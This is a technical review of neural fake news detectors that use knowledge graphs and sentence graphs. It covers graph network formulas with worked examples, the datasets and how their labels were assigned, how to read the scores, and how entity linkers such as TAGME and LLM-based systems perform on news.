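# Knowledge graphs in neural fake news detection: how entity graphs are built, combined with text, and how much they help

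## What does a fake news classifier with a knowledge graph do?

Fake news detection means predicting by computer whether a news item is fake. Detectors that work from an article's content usually treat this as document classification, taking in a whole article and outputting one label, such as fake or trusted. Some of these detectors also use a knowledge graph, a store of facts in which entities (people, places, organisations, medical procedures) are nodes and named relations are edges. Each fact is a triple, written (head entity, relation, tail entity), for instance (Rome, is the capital of, Italy). Wikidata, the open database that accompanies Wikipedia, is a well-known knowledge graph.

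### From an article to a label

In *Compare to The Knowledge*, Hu, Yang and colleagues (2021) ran their detector, CompareNet, on an article from a common test collection. The article said that mammograms are poor at detecting breast tumours, and that women whom doctors had referred for cancer treatment after a mammogram turned out not to have cancer.

The program splits the article into sentences and converts each one into a vector, which is a list of numbers. It then finds the entities that the article mentions and matches each to its Wikipedia entry, a step known as entity linking. Here "mammograms" leads to the entry on mammography. Next, the program builds a graph whose nodes are the sentences and entities. Each sentence has an edge to every other sentence and a one-way edge to each entity it mentions. (CompareNet also adds nodes for topics.) A graph neural network passes numbers along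 these edges, so that the vector for mammography reflects the sentences around the word.

CompareNet also uses Wikipedia to compute another vector for the same entity, called an entity embedding, from the entity's triples and the opening paragraph of its page. According to the paragraph on mammography, the procedure examines the breast with low-energy X-rays to detect cancer early. CompareNet compares the two vectors for each entity, condenses the sentence vectors into one vector for the document, and joins the results end to end. A final layer then uses them to output a probability for each class. Combining entity information with text in this way is called fusion.

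CompareNet labelled the mammogram article correctly. A version without the comparison step labelled it trusted, as did an earlier detector from *Do Sentence Interactions Matter?* (Vaibhav, Annasamy and Hovy, 2019), which uses only a graph of the sentences. Hu and colleagues attribute CompareNet's success to a conflict between the article and the Wikipedia entry. The conflict is loose, because the entry gives the purpose of mammography, and a procedure can fail at its purpose without strictly contradicting the entry. The network computes how well two vectors match, and a poor match does not prove that a claim is false.

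Other detectors follow the same general plan with different components. *DEAP-FAKED* (Mayank, Sharma and Sharma, 2021) uses only headlines, such as "US Officials See No Link Between Trump and Russia". It links Trump and Russia to Wikidata, averages the two entity embeddings, and joins the average to a vector for the headline. It builds no graph of the article. Both systems rely on an external graph, one that exists before the program processes any news. Other researchers extract triples from the news articles themselves to create a news-built graph.

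### Three tasks that share a vocabulary

Papers on "fact checking", "fake news" and "graphs" cover at least three tasks, and a good result on one is weak evidence of how well a method would do on the others.

The detectors described above developed from methods that check a single triple. *Computational fact checking from knowledge networks* (Ciampaglia, Shiralkar and colleagues, 2015) built a graph of 3 million entities from Wikipedia's infoboxes. It scored a statement such as "Rome is the capital of India" by the shortest path between its two entities, penalizing paths through very general nodes such as "United States". The probability that a true statement outscored a false one was 95% for film directors and world capitals and 98% for presidents' spouses, but only 61% for US state capitals. The score ignores the relation in the triple, so any two claims about Rome and Italy get the same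 score.

*Fake News Detection through Graph-based Neural Networks*, a survey by Gong, Sinnott and colleagues (2023), separates knowledge-driven methods from methods that model how a story spreads or its wider social context. In a propagation graph, the nodes are typically posts and the edges are replies or reposts. BiGCN, for example, builds a graph from the comments and retweets that follow a news item on Twitter and uses it to label the item. It may use the same kind of neural network as CompareNet, but it relies on user behaviour, which does not exist when an article first appears.

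A document classifier assigns one label to a whole text. An article can contain forty claims, most of them true, and the classifier does not have to identify the false ones. Its label is therefore less informative than a verdict on a triple, and the label's meaning depends on how the dataset's creators labeled the articles.

### Sentence vectors

One of the two common ways to make a sentence vector is to use a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which processes the words in order and updates a running vector after each one. Vaibhav and colleagues use the vector after the last word to represent the sentence. They start the word vectors at random, so the network learns what words mean only from the labelled news articles.

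BERT is a language model pretrained on a large body of general text. It computes a vector for each word using all the words before and after it in the sentence. It also computes a vector for a special marker at the start of the input, and Vaibhav and colleagues use that vector to represent the whole sentence.

### One step of a graph network

A graph network takes a vector for each node and returns new ones that mix in the neighbours. The graph convolutional network (GCN), which Kipf and Welling (2016) introduced in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, updates all the nodes at once:

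H′ = σ( D^(−1/2) (A + I) D^(−1/2) H W )

H has one row per node, holding that node's current vector. A is the adjacency matrix, with a 1 wherever an edge joins two nodes. Adding the identity matrix I gives each node an edge to itself, so the node keeps part of its own vector. D is a diagonal matrix of the nodes' edge counts, including self-edges, and it keeps nodes with many edges from producing ever larger sums. W holds weights learned in training. σ is a simple non-linear function, such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

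Suppose an article has two sentences, s1 and s2, that both mention an entity m. A two-way edge joins each sentence to m, but no edge joins the sentences to each other. Each node also has an edge to itself, so each sentence has two edges and m has three. The formula weights an edge between nodes with d and d′ edges by 1/√(dd′). A sentence's edge to itself therefore has weight 1/2, m's edge to itself has weight 1/3, and an edge between a sentence and m has weight 1/√6, or about 0.41. Suppose also that each node starts with two numbers and that W subtracts half the second from the first.

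| Node | Starting vector | Weighted sum over neighbours and itself | After W | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | (1, 0) | (0.50, 1.22) | −0.11 | 0 |
| m | (0, 3) | (1.22, 1.00) | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| s2 | (2, 0) | (1.00, 1.22) | 0.39 | 0.39 |

For example, the row for s1 is half of (1, 0) plus 0.41 times (0, 3). The second entry for both sentences was zero and is now 1.22, all of it from the entity. No information has passed from s2 to s1 yet, but a second layer would pass it through m.

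Some published detectors change the formula. Vaibhav and colleagues set the diagonal of their matrix to zero and skip the normalisation by D, so a node's new vector depends only on its neighbours' vectors. The weighted sum for m would then be (3, 0).

In a GCN the weights depend only on edge counts, so s1 and s2 contribute to m equally, whatever they contain. Veličković, Cucurull and colleagues (2017), in *Graph Attention Networks*, let training set the weights instead. Their graph attention network (GAT) gives each pair of neighbouring nodes a score and then normalises the scores:

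e_ij = LeakyReLU( aᵀ [W h_i ‖ W h_j] )

α_ij = exp(e_ij) / Σ_k exp(e_ik)

Here h_i and h_j are the node vectors, ‖ joins two vectors end to end, and a is a vector learned along with W. LeakyReLU shrinks negative numbers instead of setting them to zero as ReLU does. The sum over k covers node i and its neighbours. The new vector for node i is σ(Σ_j α_ij W h_j). If the scores for m were 0 for s1, 1 for m itself and 2 for s2, the weights would be 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67, so s2 would contribute most to m's new vector.

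Kipf and Welling designed their network mainly to label nodes, such as single papers in a citation network. A news detector has to label a whole graph, so it also needs pooling, which reduces many node vectors to one. Max pooling takes the largest number in each position. In the example, pooling over the two sentences gives 0.39, which would be the input to the final layer.

### The datasets and their labels

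Experiments on these detectors repeatedly use eight datasets. *Truth of Varying Shades* (Rashkin, Choi and colleagues, 2017) introduced the Labeled Unreliable News dataset (LUN), which combines newswire with articles from seven unreliable sites. The Satirical and Legitimate News database (SLN) is much smaller, and researchers mostly test on it. *FakeNewsNet* (Shu, Mahudeswaran and colleagues, 2018) contains two collections, PolitiFact on politics and GossipCop on celebrities. LIAR, a set of short statements, comes from *Liar, Liar Pants on Fire* (Wang, 2017), and a set of COVID-19 posts comes from *Fighting an Infodemic* (Patwa, Sharma and colleagues, 2020). Mayank and colleagues used the other two, a collection of health misinformation called CoAID and a set of headlines from a competition on the website Kaggle.

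| Dataset | Size | Text length | Classes | Who assigned the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LUN | 48,854 training and 3,000 test articles | Whole articles; averages per source run from 204 to 1,169 tokens | Trusted, satire, hoax, propaganda | Nobody per article; the label follows the outlet |
| SLN | 360 articles, 180 per class | Whole articles | Trusted, satire | Nobody per article; the label follows the outlet |
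| PolitiFact | 432 fake and 624 real articles | Whole articles | Fake, real | PolitiFact's journalists and experts |
| GossipCop | 5,323 fake and 16,817 real articles | Whole articles | Fake, real | Fake: GossipCop's fact-checkers. Real: the outlet, E! Online |
| LIAR | 12,836 statements | 17.9 tokens on average | Six grades, from "pants on fire" to "true" | PolitiFact's editors |
| COVID-19 posts | 5,100 fake and 5,600 real posts | 27 words on average | Fake, real | Fake: mostly fact-checking sites. Real: official or verified accounts, then a human reader |
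| Kaggle Fake News titles | 20,387 items, about 14,000 after filtering | Headlines only | Fake, true | Mayank and colleagues do not say |
| CoAID | 4,251 items, 632 after filtering | Headlines only | Fake, true | Mayank and colleagues do not say |

Fact-checkers judged every item in LIAR and PolitiFact. In LUN and SLN, the label depends on the outlet, so an article from The Onion is labelled satire and one from The Natural News propaganda, whatever it contains. In GossipCop and the COVID-19 posts, most of the fake labels come from fact-checkers, while items are labelled real because they come from sources chosen as trustworthy. When labels depend on the source, a classifier can score well by recognising the outlet.

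Rashkin and colleagues guarded against this by making LUN's test set out-of-source, meaning that its articles come from different outlets than the training articles. The training articles come from The Onion, American News, Activist Report and part of the English Gigaword newswire archive. The test articles come from The Borowitz Report and Clickhole for satire, DC Gazette for hoaxes, The Natural News for propaganda, and two other newswire services.

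SLN offers a weaker version. Its satire comes from The Onion and The Beaverton, and its trusted articles come from the Toronto Star and the New York Times. Vaibhav and colleagues, who train on LUN and test on SLN, report that the two datasets share one source, presumably The Onion. The datasets may share two, since Rashkin and colleagues also quote New York Times text among their trusted examples and did not hold that newspaper back for testing.

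A fact-checker's label can be attached to the wrong text. Shu and colleagues started from published verdicts and then had to find the articles they referred to. When a page had disappeared, they looked in a web archive or took the closest match from a Google search. GossipCop's headlines often state the correction, as in a story that Jennifer Aniston was "NOT" wearing an engagement ring from Brad Pitt, so the program removed the negative words and searched for what remained. This will usually find the original story, but it isn't guaranteed to.

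The checking behind LIAR is better documented. Each rating comes with a report that explains the verdict, and when Wang's team reviewed a sample of these reports, their agreement with PolitiFact reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.82. (Kappa corrects for chance agreement, and 1 is perfect.)

Mayank and colleagues filtered both datasets they used. They removed terms that gave away the label, such as "New York Times" in a headline, and then dropped every item whose entities they could not link to Wikidata. Filtering removed about 85% of the items in CoAID. They held out a fifth of the rest for testing, roughly 126 headlines, so each headline accounts for 0.8 percentage points of accuracy.

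### How to read the scores

Most of these experiments report F1. Precision is the share of articles labelled fake that are fake, and recall is the share of fake articles that the classifier catches. F1 is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each class. Micro F1 is a single F1 score calculated from the pooled decisions for all classes, and it equals accuracy when every article has exactly one label.

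The difference matters when one class is much larger than the other. On GossipCop, a program that labelled everything real would be right 76% of the time. Its F1 would be 0.86 on the real class and zero on the fake class, for a macro F1 of 0.43.

Scores from different datasets are not comparable either, and a gain of two points can mean quite different things on two datasets. Patwa and colleagues reached an F1 of 93.3% on the COVID-19 posts with a support vector machine, a simple classifier that here used only weighted word counts. On LIAR, which has six grades, Wang's best text-only network had an accuracy of 27.0%, against 20.8% for always choosing the most common grade.

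### Why add a graph?

Researchers usually give two reasons for adding a knowledge graph to a classifier that already has the text.

Style can mislead a fake news classifier because a writer can change the style of a false story and leave the falsehood in place. *Evaluation of Fake News Detection with Knowledge-Enhanced Language Models* (Whitehouse, Weyde and colleagues, 2022) notes that this is fairly easy and that software could do it. Unreliable articles still tend to differ in style from trusted ones. In LUN, Rashkin and colleagues found swear words seven times as often in unreliable articles as in trusted ones, and number words less than half as often. *Combating Misinformation in the Age of LLMs* (Chen and Shu, 2023) collects similar findings about informal and sensational language.

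Writing style also depends partly on the outlet. Rashkin and colleagues' classifier, which used the frequencies of words and short phrases, scored an F1 of 91% on new articles from its training outlets and 65% on articles from unfamiliar ones. Some cues, such as web links, have nothing to do with writing style. Whitehouse and colleagues found links in 95.3% of the real COVID-19 posts and 42.3% of the fake ones. A link is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in one dataset but has no bearing on whether the post is true.

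The other reason is that an article leaves out facts about the entities it names. The mammogram story did not explain what mammography is for, and a classifier with only the text, and no earlier training on the subject, has no source for that fact. Whitehouse and colleagues extend the argument to language models such as BERT, which learn from raw text and have no explicit connection to entities and relations. They add that if a detector looks up facts in a knowledge base each time it runs, its operators can update those facts without retraining the model, and the detector might then flag a new false story before anyone has labelled an example.

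This second argument has weakened as language models have grown. Chen and Shu point out that a large language model can store much more knowledge than a single knowledge graph, and they were writing about ChatGPT and GPT-4, which are now several generations old. They add that a model's knowledge may be out of date, or limited in specialised fields such as healthcare. A graph would still be useful in those cases, provided its own entries are current.

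## What does a graph of an article's sentences add?

The simplest graph in this literature has the sentences of one article as its nodes and no entities. Vaibhav and colleagues proposed it in 2019, and later detectors, including CompareNet, added entity nodes to it. Judging what the entities contribute requires knowing what the sentence graph does without them.

### From an observation to a network

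Vaibhav and colleagues began with a pattern they noticed in SLN. They computed a BERT vector for each sentence of an article and plotted the vectors with t-SNE, which places similar vectors close together. In a satirical article, all the sentences seemed alike. In a trusted one, sentences from different parts of the article were less similar, which the researchers attributed to sections covering different sets of facts. The plot shows only one article of each kind, so it doesn't show how common the pattern is.

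They also used a graph because an LSTM that processes a long article word by word has trouble learning from the early sentences. The training signal shrinks as it passes back through hundreds of steps. In a graph with an edge between every pair of sentences, any two sentences are one step apart, but the graph ignores their order.

An LSTM turns each sentence into a vector, starting from random word vectors of 100 numbers. One GCN or GAT layer then computes a new vector of 32 numbers for each sentence from the vectors of the others. Max pooling reduces these to a single vector for the article, and a linear layer turns that into a score for each class. One variant adds a self-attention layer after the GCN, which replaces each sentence's vector with a weighted average of all of them. The other variant gives the GAT two attention heads, each with its own set of weights, and joins their results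 end to end.

Vaibhav and colleagues compared these models with three networks that have no graph. The first is an LSTM that processes the whole article and keeps only its last vector. The second is a convolutional network (CNN) that takes three words at a time and max-pools the results. The third computes a BERT vector for each sentence and runs an LSTM over those vectors.

### The results on unfamiliar outlets

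For the two-way test, they trained on the satirical and trusted articles in LUN's training set and tested on all 360 articles in SLN. For the four-way test, they trained on 80% of LUN's training set, validated on the other 20%, and tested on LUN's out-of-source test set. The table gives macro-averaged recall for SLN. The four-way scores in the paper are micro F1, and the macro F1 scores come from its code repository, MysteryVaibhav's *Using Semantics to Understand Fake News*.

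| Model | SLN recall | LUN-test micro F1 | LUN-test macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 67.5 | 54.04 | 52.6 |
| LSTM | 81.4 | 55.05 | 52.5 |
| BERT vectors + LSTM | 78.1 | 54.87 | 54.0 |
| GCN | 85.0 | 65.0 | 63.8 |
| GCN + attention | 86.9 | 67.08 | 66.4 |
| GAT | 86.1 | 65.51 | 63.8 |
| GAT, two heads | 88.9 | 66.95 | 66.4 |

On SLN, the plain GCN classified 13 more articles correctly than the LSTM, and the GAT with two heads classified 27 more. The gain on LUN-test is much larger. Ten points there means about 300 more correct labels out of 3,000, which is too many to blame on the luck of the sample, although the articles come from only six outlets. (On validation articles from the training outlets, the graph models all scored above 96.)

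The LSTM was a weak baseline, however. Rashkin and colleagues' word-frequency classifier had already scored 65% on LUN-test. Vaibhav and colleagues write that all their models beat this result, but the plain GCN only equals it, and the best variant scores two points higher.

The GAT with two heads was 87% accurate on a third collection, which has 150 political articles split evenly between trusted news and satire. The collection's creators had reported 91%, but they had trained and tested within the collection. Some of the satire in the collection comes from The Onion, which also supplied the GAT's training satire, so the 87% does not purely measure accuracy on new outlets.

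### What the plain GCN computes

Call the sentence vectors z₁ to zₙ, and let Z be the matrix that has them as rows. The layer computes σ(EZW), where E is the matrix of edges, W holds learned weights and σ is LeakyReLU. In the plain GCN every entry of E is 1, except for the zeros on the diagonal. Row i of EZ is therefore the sum of all the sentence vectors except the sentence's own:

(EZ)ᵢ = (z₁ + z₂ + … + zₙ) − zᵢ

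The edge set E depends only on the number of sentences. Any two articles with twenty sentences have the same graph, whatever they are about, so the edges carry no information specific to either.

Suppose an article has three sentences and W leaves vectors unchanged. The numbers are all positive, so LeakyReLU leaves them unchanged too. The three vectors add up to (7, 6).

| Node | Sentence vector | After the GCN layer |
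|---|---|---|
| s1 | (1, 2) | (7, 6) − (1, 2) = (6, 4) |
| s2 | (2, 1) | (7, 6) − (2, 1) = (5, 5) |
| s3 | (4, 3) | (7, 6) − (4, 3) = (3, 3) |
| Max pooling | (4, 3) | (6, 5) |

Max pooling makes the result simpler still. In each position, the largest value belongs to the sentence whose own number was smallest, because the layer subtracted the least from it. LeakyReLU never changes which of two numbers is larger, so this holds for any W. If uᵢ = zᵢW, the k-th number in the article's vector is

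pₖ = σ( Σⱼ uⱼₖ − minᵢ uᵢₖ )

For each position k, the network adds up the k-th numbers of all the sentence vectors and leaves out the smallest. In the example this gives (7, 6) − (1, 1) = (6, 5), as in the table. One line of code could do this without a graph. The improvement over the LSTM therefore comes from how the model pools its sentences. Each sentence gets its own vector and a short path to the output, while the baseline carries everything forward to the last word in one running vector. The natural control would be to keep the sentence LSTM and max-pool its vectors directly, which in the example gives (4, 3). Vaibhav and colleagues do not report that experiment.

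The formula also bears on the observation about satire. If mₖ is the average of the k-th numbers, the expression inside σ equals (n − 1)mₖ + (mₖ − minᵢ uᵢₖ). The second term measures how far the sentences spread out and is zero when they are all alike, but in an article of twenty sentences the layer adds it to nineteen times the average. Training could find a W that keeps the average small in some positions, so the network may still detect uniformity, though the design doesn't favor this. The first term also grows with the number of sentences, which gives the classifier a rough measure of the article's length. That could help on LUN, where average length differs more than fivefold between sources.

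In their survey, Gong and colleagues describe this model with the standard GCN formula, which includes self-edges and divides by edge counts. That version does even less on a fully connected graph. Each of the n sentences has n edges, so every weight is 1/n and each sentence receives the same average of all the vectors. After one layer all the nodes are identical, and max pooling simply returns the vector they share.

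### Edges that depend on the article

One variant does use a different graph for each article. Its edge weights come from a copy of BERT trained to rate how close two sentences are in meaning. Suppose it rates s1 and s2 as very similar (0.9) and s3 as unlike both (0.2). Node s1 then receives 0.9 × (2, 1) + 0.2 × (4, 3) = (2.6, 1.5), and the pooled vector for the article is (2.6, 2.4). If all three pairs scored 0.9, the pooled vector would be (5.4, 4.5). The uniformity of an article's sentences now directly affects the output, as it must if the model is to use the observation about satire.

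Vaibhav and colleagues concluded that the similarity model had little impact and, given the computation it required, left it out of the four-way test. On SLN, it raised recall from 85.0 to 86.3 for the plain GCN, or about five articles, and from 86.9 to 87.8 for the GCN with attention, or about three. Both gains are smaller than the standard error, which is almost two points for a score near 85% on 360 articles.

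The repository has more evidence on this point, including a second run with a different development set (the articles used to compare versions of a model during training). The development articles came from LUN-test in the paper's two-way test but from the training outlets in the second run, so LUN-test could be used as an extra test. The accuracies on SLN were as follows.

| Model | First run, equal edges | First run, similarity edges | Second run, equal edges | Second run, similarity edges |
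|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 85.0 | 86.4 | 85.8 | 83.9 |
| GCN + attention | 86.6 | 87.8 | 85.3 | 85.6 |
| GAT | 86.1 | 87.5 | 86.4 | 85.3 |
| GAT, two heads | 88.6 | 84.7 | 84.7 | 86.9 |

Similarity edges helped in five of the eight comparisons and hurt in three, and the average change is close to zero. With equal edges, the GAT with two heads, the best model in the paper, ranked first in the first run and last among the graph models in the second, so the ranking of the graph models looks like noise. Their advantage over the LSTM on SLN looks real, since every graph model beat the LSTM's scores of 81.4 and 81.1 in the two runs.

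That advantage mostly disappears on the satirical and trusted articles of LUN-test. In the second run, the LSTM reached 91.5%, while the eight graph models ranged from 89.7% to 94.2%, with three below the LSTM. Most of the ten-point gain in the four-way test therefore probably comes from the hoaxes and propaganda.

A GAT also sets its weights separately for each article, but it compares sentences only in a limited way. If the vector a in its scoring formula is split into two halves, a₁ and a₂, the score for sentences i and j is LeakyReLU(a₁ᵀW hᵢ + a₂ᵀW hⱼ). For a given sentence i, the first term is constant, so only the second can affect how its neighbours are ranked. Each attention head therefore has a single ranking of the article's sentences by importance, which it applies to every sentence's neighbours.

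This fits the attention maps that Vaibhav and colleagues published. In a trusted article, nearly all the attention weight fell on two sentences, each the first of its paragraph, while in a satirical article the weight was more spread out. They took the two sentences as a sign that the trusted article contains clusters of similar sentences. But attention weights do not measure similarity, and a simpler reading is that the two opening sentences helped the network predict the label.

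### Later encoders and later graphs

The argument for the sentence graph was that LSTMs handle long texts poorly. Transformers such as BERT have less trouble because they connect all the words directly. BERT accepts only about 500 tokens at a time, but *From Global to Local* (Ldallitsakool, Bugueño and de Melo, 2026) describes how Longformer and BigBird removed that limit in 2020 by having each token attend mainly to nearby tokens. These models can process most news articles in a single pass.

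Recent work on sentence graphs starts from pretrained sentence vectors and compares ways of drawing edges between them. Bugueño and de Melo (2025), in *Rethinking Graph-Based Document Classification*, trained GATs on several graphs of the same articles. One of their datasets has 1,270 news articles labelled for hyperpartisanship, meaning blind allegiance to one political side, rather than for being fake. On this dataset, accuracy was 94.6% with the fully connected graph, between 91.2% and 92.8% with four sparser graphs that joined adjacent, nearby or similar sentences, and 95.0% with edges learned by a self-attention model.

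These figures are questionable. The self-attention model that supplied the learned edges reached only 76.4% when it classified the articles itself. Ldallitsakool and colleagues list the 2025 study's sparser graphs as baselines, with accuracies of 75.9% to 76.7%. They do not list the fully connected graph, so its lead over the sparser ones remains unconfirmed.

On the lower figures, the shape of the graph hardly matters for articles of this length, about 20 sentences on average. The four hand-designed graphs score within a point of each other. The best result, 77.8%, came from edges that Ldallitsakool and colleagues learned with a sliding window of attention. That model classified about seven more of the 625 test articles correctly than the best hand-designed graph did. The shape mattered more for scientific papers averaging 539 sentences, where learned edges reached 86.3% and the best hand-designed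 graph 84.2%.

Ldallitsakool and colleagues also measured how much the graph network adds to attention alone. On the hyperpartisan articles, their sliding-window model scored 72.5% to 74.1% as a classifier, depending on window size. A GAT trained on all the edges from that model scored 76.2% to 76.5%. The gain was a consistent two to four points, but the self-attention model from 2025, which had no window and no graph network, had already reached 76.4%. The GAT seems to restore the long-distance connections that the window cut off and add little else.

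*Bridging Thoughts and Words* (Wang, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of linking every sentence to every other in fake news detection. Its detector, InSide, normally links each sentence only to those within a fixed distance and to the entities it mentions. Distant sentences that mention the same entity are therefore connected in two steps, so the graph differs from one article to the next. Linking every sentence to every other instead lowered macro F1 by 0.8 to 2.0 points across four datasets. Keeping the distance limit but removing the entities lowered it by 1.0 to 2.9 points. In both experiments, the largest or nearly the largest drop was on a dataset with only 100 test articles, where two points is about two articles.

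The full InSide model scored a macro F1 of 86.5 on GossipCop, against 78.8 for a fine-tuned BERT. InSide also uses a large language model's analysis of why the author wrote the article, so this comparison does not show how much of the gain comes from the sentence graph.

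## How are entities linked to a knowledge graph and turned into vectors?

Detectors such as InSide and CompareNet add entities to the sentence graph. To do so, they have to match each mention in the article to the right knowledge graph entry and then represent that entry as a vector. Errors at either stage pass through to the classifier.

### From a name to a vector

Mayank and colleagues use the example headline "US Officials See No Link Between Trump and Russia". Turning its words into a set of vectors takes up to five steps.

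1. Mention detection finds the words that refer to entities, here "Trump" and "Russia". (Mayank and colleagues count only these two, although "US" is a third.)
2. Candidate generation lists the entries that each mention could refer to. For "Trump", these include Donald Trump, his relatives and his company.
3. Disambiguation selects one candidate per mention.
4. Neighbour retrieval collects triples that contain the chosen entity, such as (Trump, gender, male). Mayank and colleagues skip this step, on the grounds that a trained vector already reflects an entity's neighbours.
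5. Vector lookup fetches the entity's embedding from a table computed in advance.

Entity linking covers the first three steps, which detectors carry out differently. Mayank and colleagues use a named-entity recogniser, a network that marks the names of people, places and organisations. They then send each name to Wikidata's lookup service and take the most similar entry. The recogniser looks for names, so it would probably miss "mammograms". The lookup appears to use only the name, so "Trump" would lead to the same entry whatever the rest of the headline says.

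*Knowledge Graph informed Fake News Classification via Heterogeneous Representation Ensembles* (Koloski, Stepišnik Perdih and colleagues, 2021) uses string matching to link entities. The program removes punctuation and very common words, reduces the remaining words to their dictionary forms, and searches for sequences of one to three words that exactly match a name in the graph. This is simple and finds common nouns as well as names, but the clean-up damages some names. For example, "United States" becomes "united state", and the band name "The Who" disappears because both words count as common.

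String matching also ignores context. *Seeing and Knowing in the Wild* (Zhou, Halilaj and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "Mercury", which can mean a planet or a metal depending on the surrounding text.

### How TAGME chooses between candidates

CompareNet and many other detectors use TAGME, which Ferragina and Scaiella (2010) introduced in *Fast and accurate annotation of short texts with Wikipedia pages*. TAGME resolves ambiguous mentions by comparing them with the other entities in the text.

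TAGME starts from the links that Wikipedia's editors have made. It has a dictionary of about 3 million anchors, which are the words that carry a link, and stores two statistics for them. A phrase's link probability is the share of its appearances in Wikipedia that are links. A page's commonness for a given anchor is the share of that anchor's links that lead to the page.

Ferragina and Scaiella give the example "Diego Maradona won against Mexico". In the 2009 Wikipedia, links with the text "Diego Maradona" all led to one page, but links with the text "Mexico" led to 154 different pages, including those on the country and its football team. "Won" and "against" also appeared as link text.

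To choose a page for "Mexico", TAGME measures how closely each candidate is related to the candidates for the other anchors. Two pages are related if many of the same pages link to both:

rel(p, q) = 1 − [ log max(|P|, |Q|) − log |P ∩ Q| ] / [ log W − log min(|P|, |Q|) ]

P and Q are the sets of pages that link to p and q, and W is the number of pages in Wikipedia. (Ferragina and Scaiella print the formula without the "1 −". That version is a distance, which falls as the pages share more links, whereas their method needs a number that rises.)

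Suppose that Wikipedia has 2.7 million pages and that 2,000 of them link to Maradona's. The other figures in this table are also invented.

| Candidate for "Mexico" | Pages linking to it | Of these, pages also linking to Maradona | Relatedness to Maradona | Commonness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The country | 40,000 | 100 | 0.17 | 90% |
| The national football team | 1,000 | 200 | 0.71 | 3% |

Every other anchor b in the text then votes on each candidate p. The vote is an average over b's own candidates q, weighted by their commonness:

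vote_b(p) = (1/n) Σ_q rel(q, p) × commonness(q)

Here n is the number of candidates for b. TAGME adds up the votes, keeps the candidates whose totals are within about 30% of the highest, and picks the most common of those. With votes from Maradona alone, the football team scores 0.71 and the country 0.17. The country falls below the cut-off of 0.50, so TAGME picks the team, even though editors rarely mean it by "Mexico".

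The formula gives ambiguous anchors very little influence. Relatedness is at most 1 and the commonness values sum to at most 1, so the vote of an anchor with n candidates is at most 1/n. TAGME discards candidates with a commonness below 2%, which leaves at most 50 per anchor, but a name with one meaning can still carry 50 times the weight of a highly ambiguous one.

In a final pruning step, TAGME averages each anchor's link probability with the chosen page's mean relatedness to the other chosen pages, and drops the link if the result is below 0.2. This is meant to remove links that add little, such as those on the words "won" and "against".

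TAGME takes less than two milliseconds per anchor, partly because it ignores all words that are not anchors. Ferragina and Scaiella tried using the surrounding text and found that it made the program slower or less accurate. The voting scheme assumes that entities in the same text are related. A false story may mention a politician and a disease that no Wikipedia page connects, and the votes are then unreliable for identifying either one.

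### How accurate are linkers on news?

Ferragina and Scaiella tested TAGME on Wikipedia fragments of about 30 words each. When it only had to select a page for each known anchor, its F1 was 91.2%, compared with 86.3% for always choosing the most common page. When it also had to select which phrases to link, its F1 was 76.2%.

In *A Fair and In-Depth Evaluation of Existing End-to-End Entity Linking Systems*, Bast, Hertel and Prange (2023) ran TAGME's public service on the same collection and got only 57.5%. They used all of the data because they could not reconstruct the original test split. They also compared TAGME with newer linkers on five benchmarks. Three contain news: AIDA has 231 Reuters articles from the 1990s, MSNBC has 20 articles from 2007, and News-Fair has passages from 40 randomly selected web articles. The other two are a set of Wikipedia passages and a set of 50 hand-written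 sentences.

The table gives averages over all five, in per cent. The baseline finds names with a standard recogniser and always chooses the most common entity.

| Linker | F1 for finding mentions | Accuracy in choosing the entity | Overall F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAGME (2010) | 54.2 | 80.7 | 43.0 |
| Baseline | 74.0 | 63.8 | 46.3 |
| REL (2020) | 82.3 | 83.0 | 67.7 |
| GENRE (2021) | 74.2 | 87.4 | 64.6 |
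| ReFinED (2022) | 82.7 | 89.2 | 73.3 |

The overall F1 is roughly the product of the other two columns, because a link counts only if both the mention and the entity are correct. TAGME loses most of its points on mentions because it links hundreds of lower-case words that the benchmarks do not treat as entities.

Some of those links may be useful to a fake news detector. CompareNet, for example, depended on the link from "mammograms" to mammography, which a benchmark limited to names would count as an error. When Bast and colleagues ignored TAGME's links for common nouns, TAGME beat the baseline on most benchmarks but was still weak.

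Some recent linkers use large language models. *LELA* (Haffoudhi, Suchanek and Holzenberger, 2026) illustrates its method with the sentence "France hosted the 2024 Olympics in Paris". LELA first searches the knowledge base for entities that "Paris" could refer to, such as the city and an 1897 novel by Émile Zola. It then asks a smaller language model whether each candidate fits, and scores the candidate by the probability the model gives to "yes" rather than "no". A large language model receives the ten highest-scoring candidates with their descriptions and selects one. LELA repeats this selection ten times and takes the majority answer. None of these steps requires training on labelled links.

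Haffoudhi, Dobričić and colleagues (2026) added mention detection to the system in a second paper, also titled *LELA*, and tested it on the news portion of the Elgold benchmark. In *Harnessing Deep LLM Participation for Robust Entity Linking*, Hou, Zhang and Meng (2025) compared linkers on AIDA and MSNBC with the mentions already marked, which makes the task easier. The table shows the F1 scores from both papers.

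| Linker | Uses a large language model | Elgold news, mentions not marked | AIDA, mentions marked | MSNBC, mentions marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLINK | No | 68.2 | 80.7 | 86.5 |
| REL | No | not tested | 80.5 | 93.0 |
| ReFinED | No | 78.4 | 84.0 | 89.1 |
| ReLiK | No | 76.5 | not tested | not tested |
| ChatEL | Yes | not tested | 82.1 | 88.1 |
| DeepEL | Yes | not tested | 79.9 | 90.5 |
| LELA | Yes | 74.7 | not tested | not tested |

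On these three sets of news articles, linkers with large language models did no better than the best linker without one, but the differences are small. The Elgold scores have margins of about three points, and MSNBC has only 656 mentions, according to *Leveraging the Power of Large Language Models in Entity Linking* (2025), so REL's lead over DeepEL there amounts to about 16 mentions. DeepEL did have a clear lead on two other news datasets that Hou and colleagues used, scoring 81.2 on REU and 85.7 on RSS, against 71.2 and 76.7 for BLINK, the best linker without a large language model. Across all ten of their datasets, DeepEL averaged 82.5 and BLINK 77.0.

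*Select, Don't Train* (Polat, Daza and colleagues, 2026) reports a higher score on AIDA, an F1 of 92.3, using GPT-5.4-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models. For each marked mention, the model chose among 16 candidates supplied by a trained search model. The search model's own first choice gave an F1 of 88.2. With candidates from BM25, a keyword search that needs no training, GPT-5.4-mini scored 89.1.

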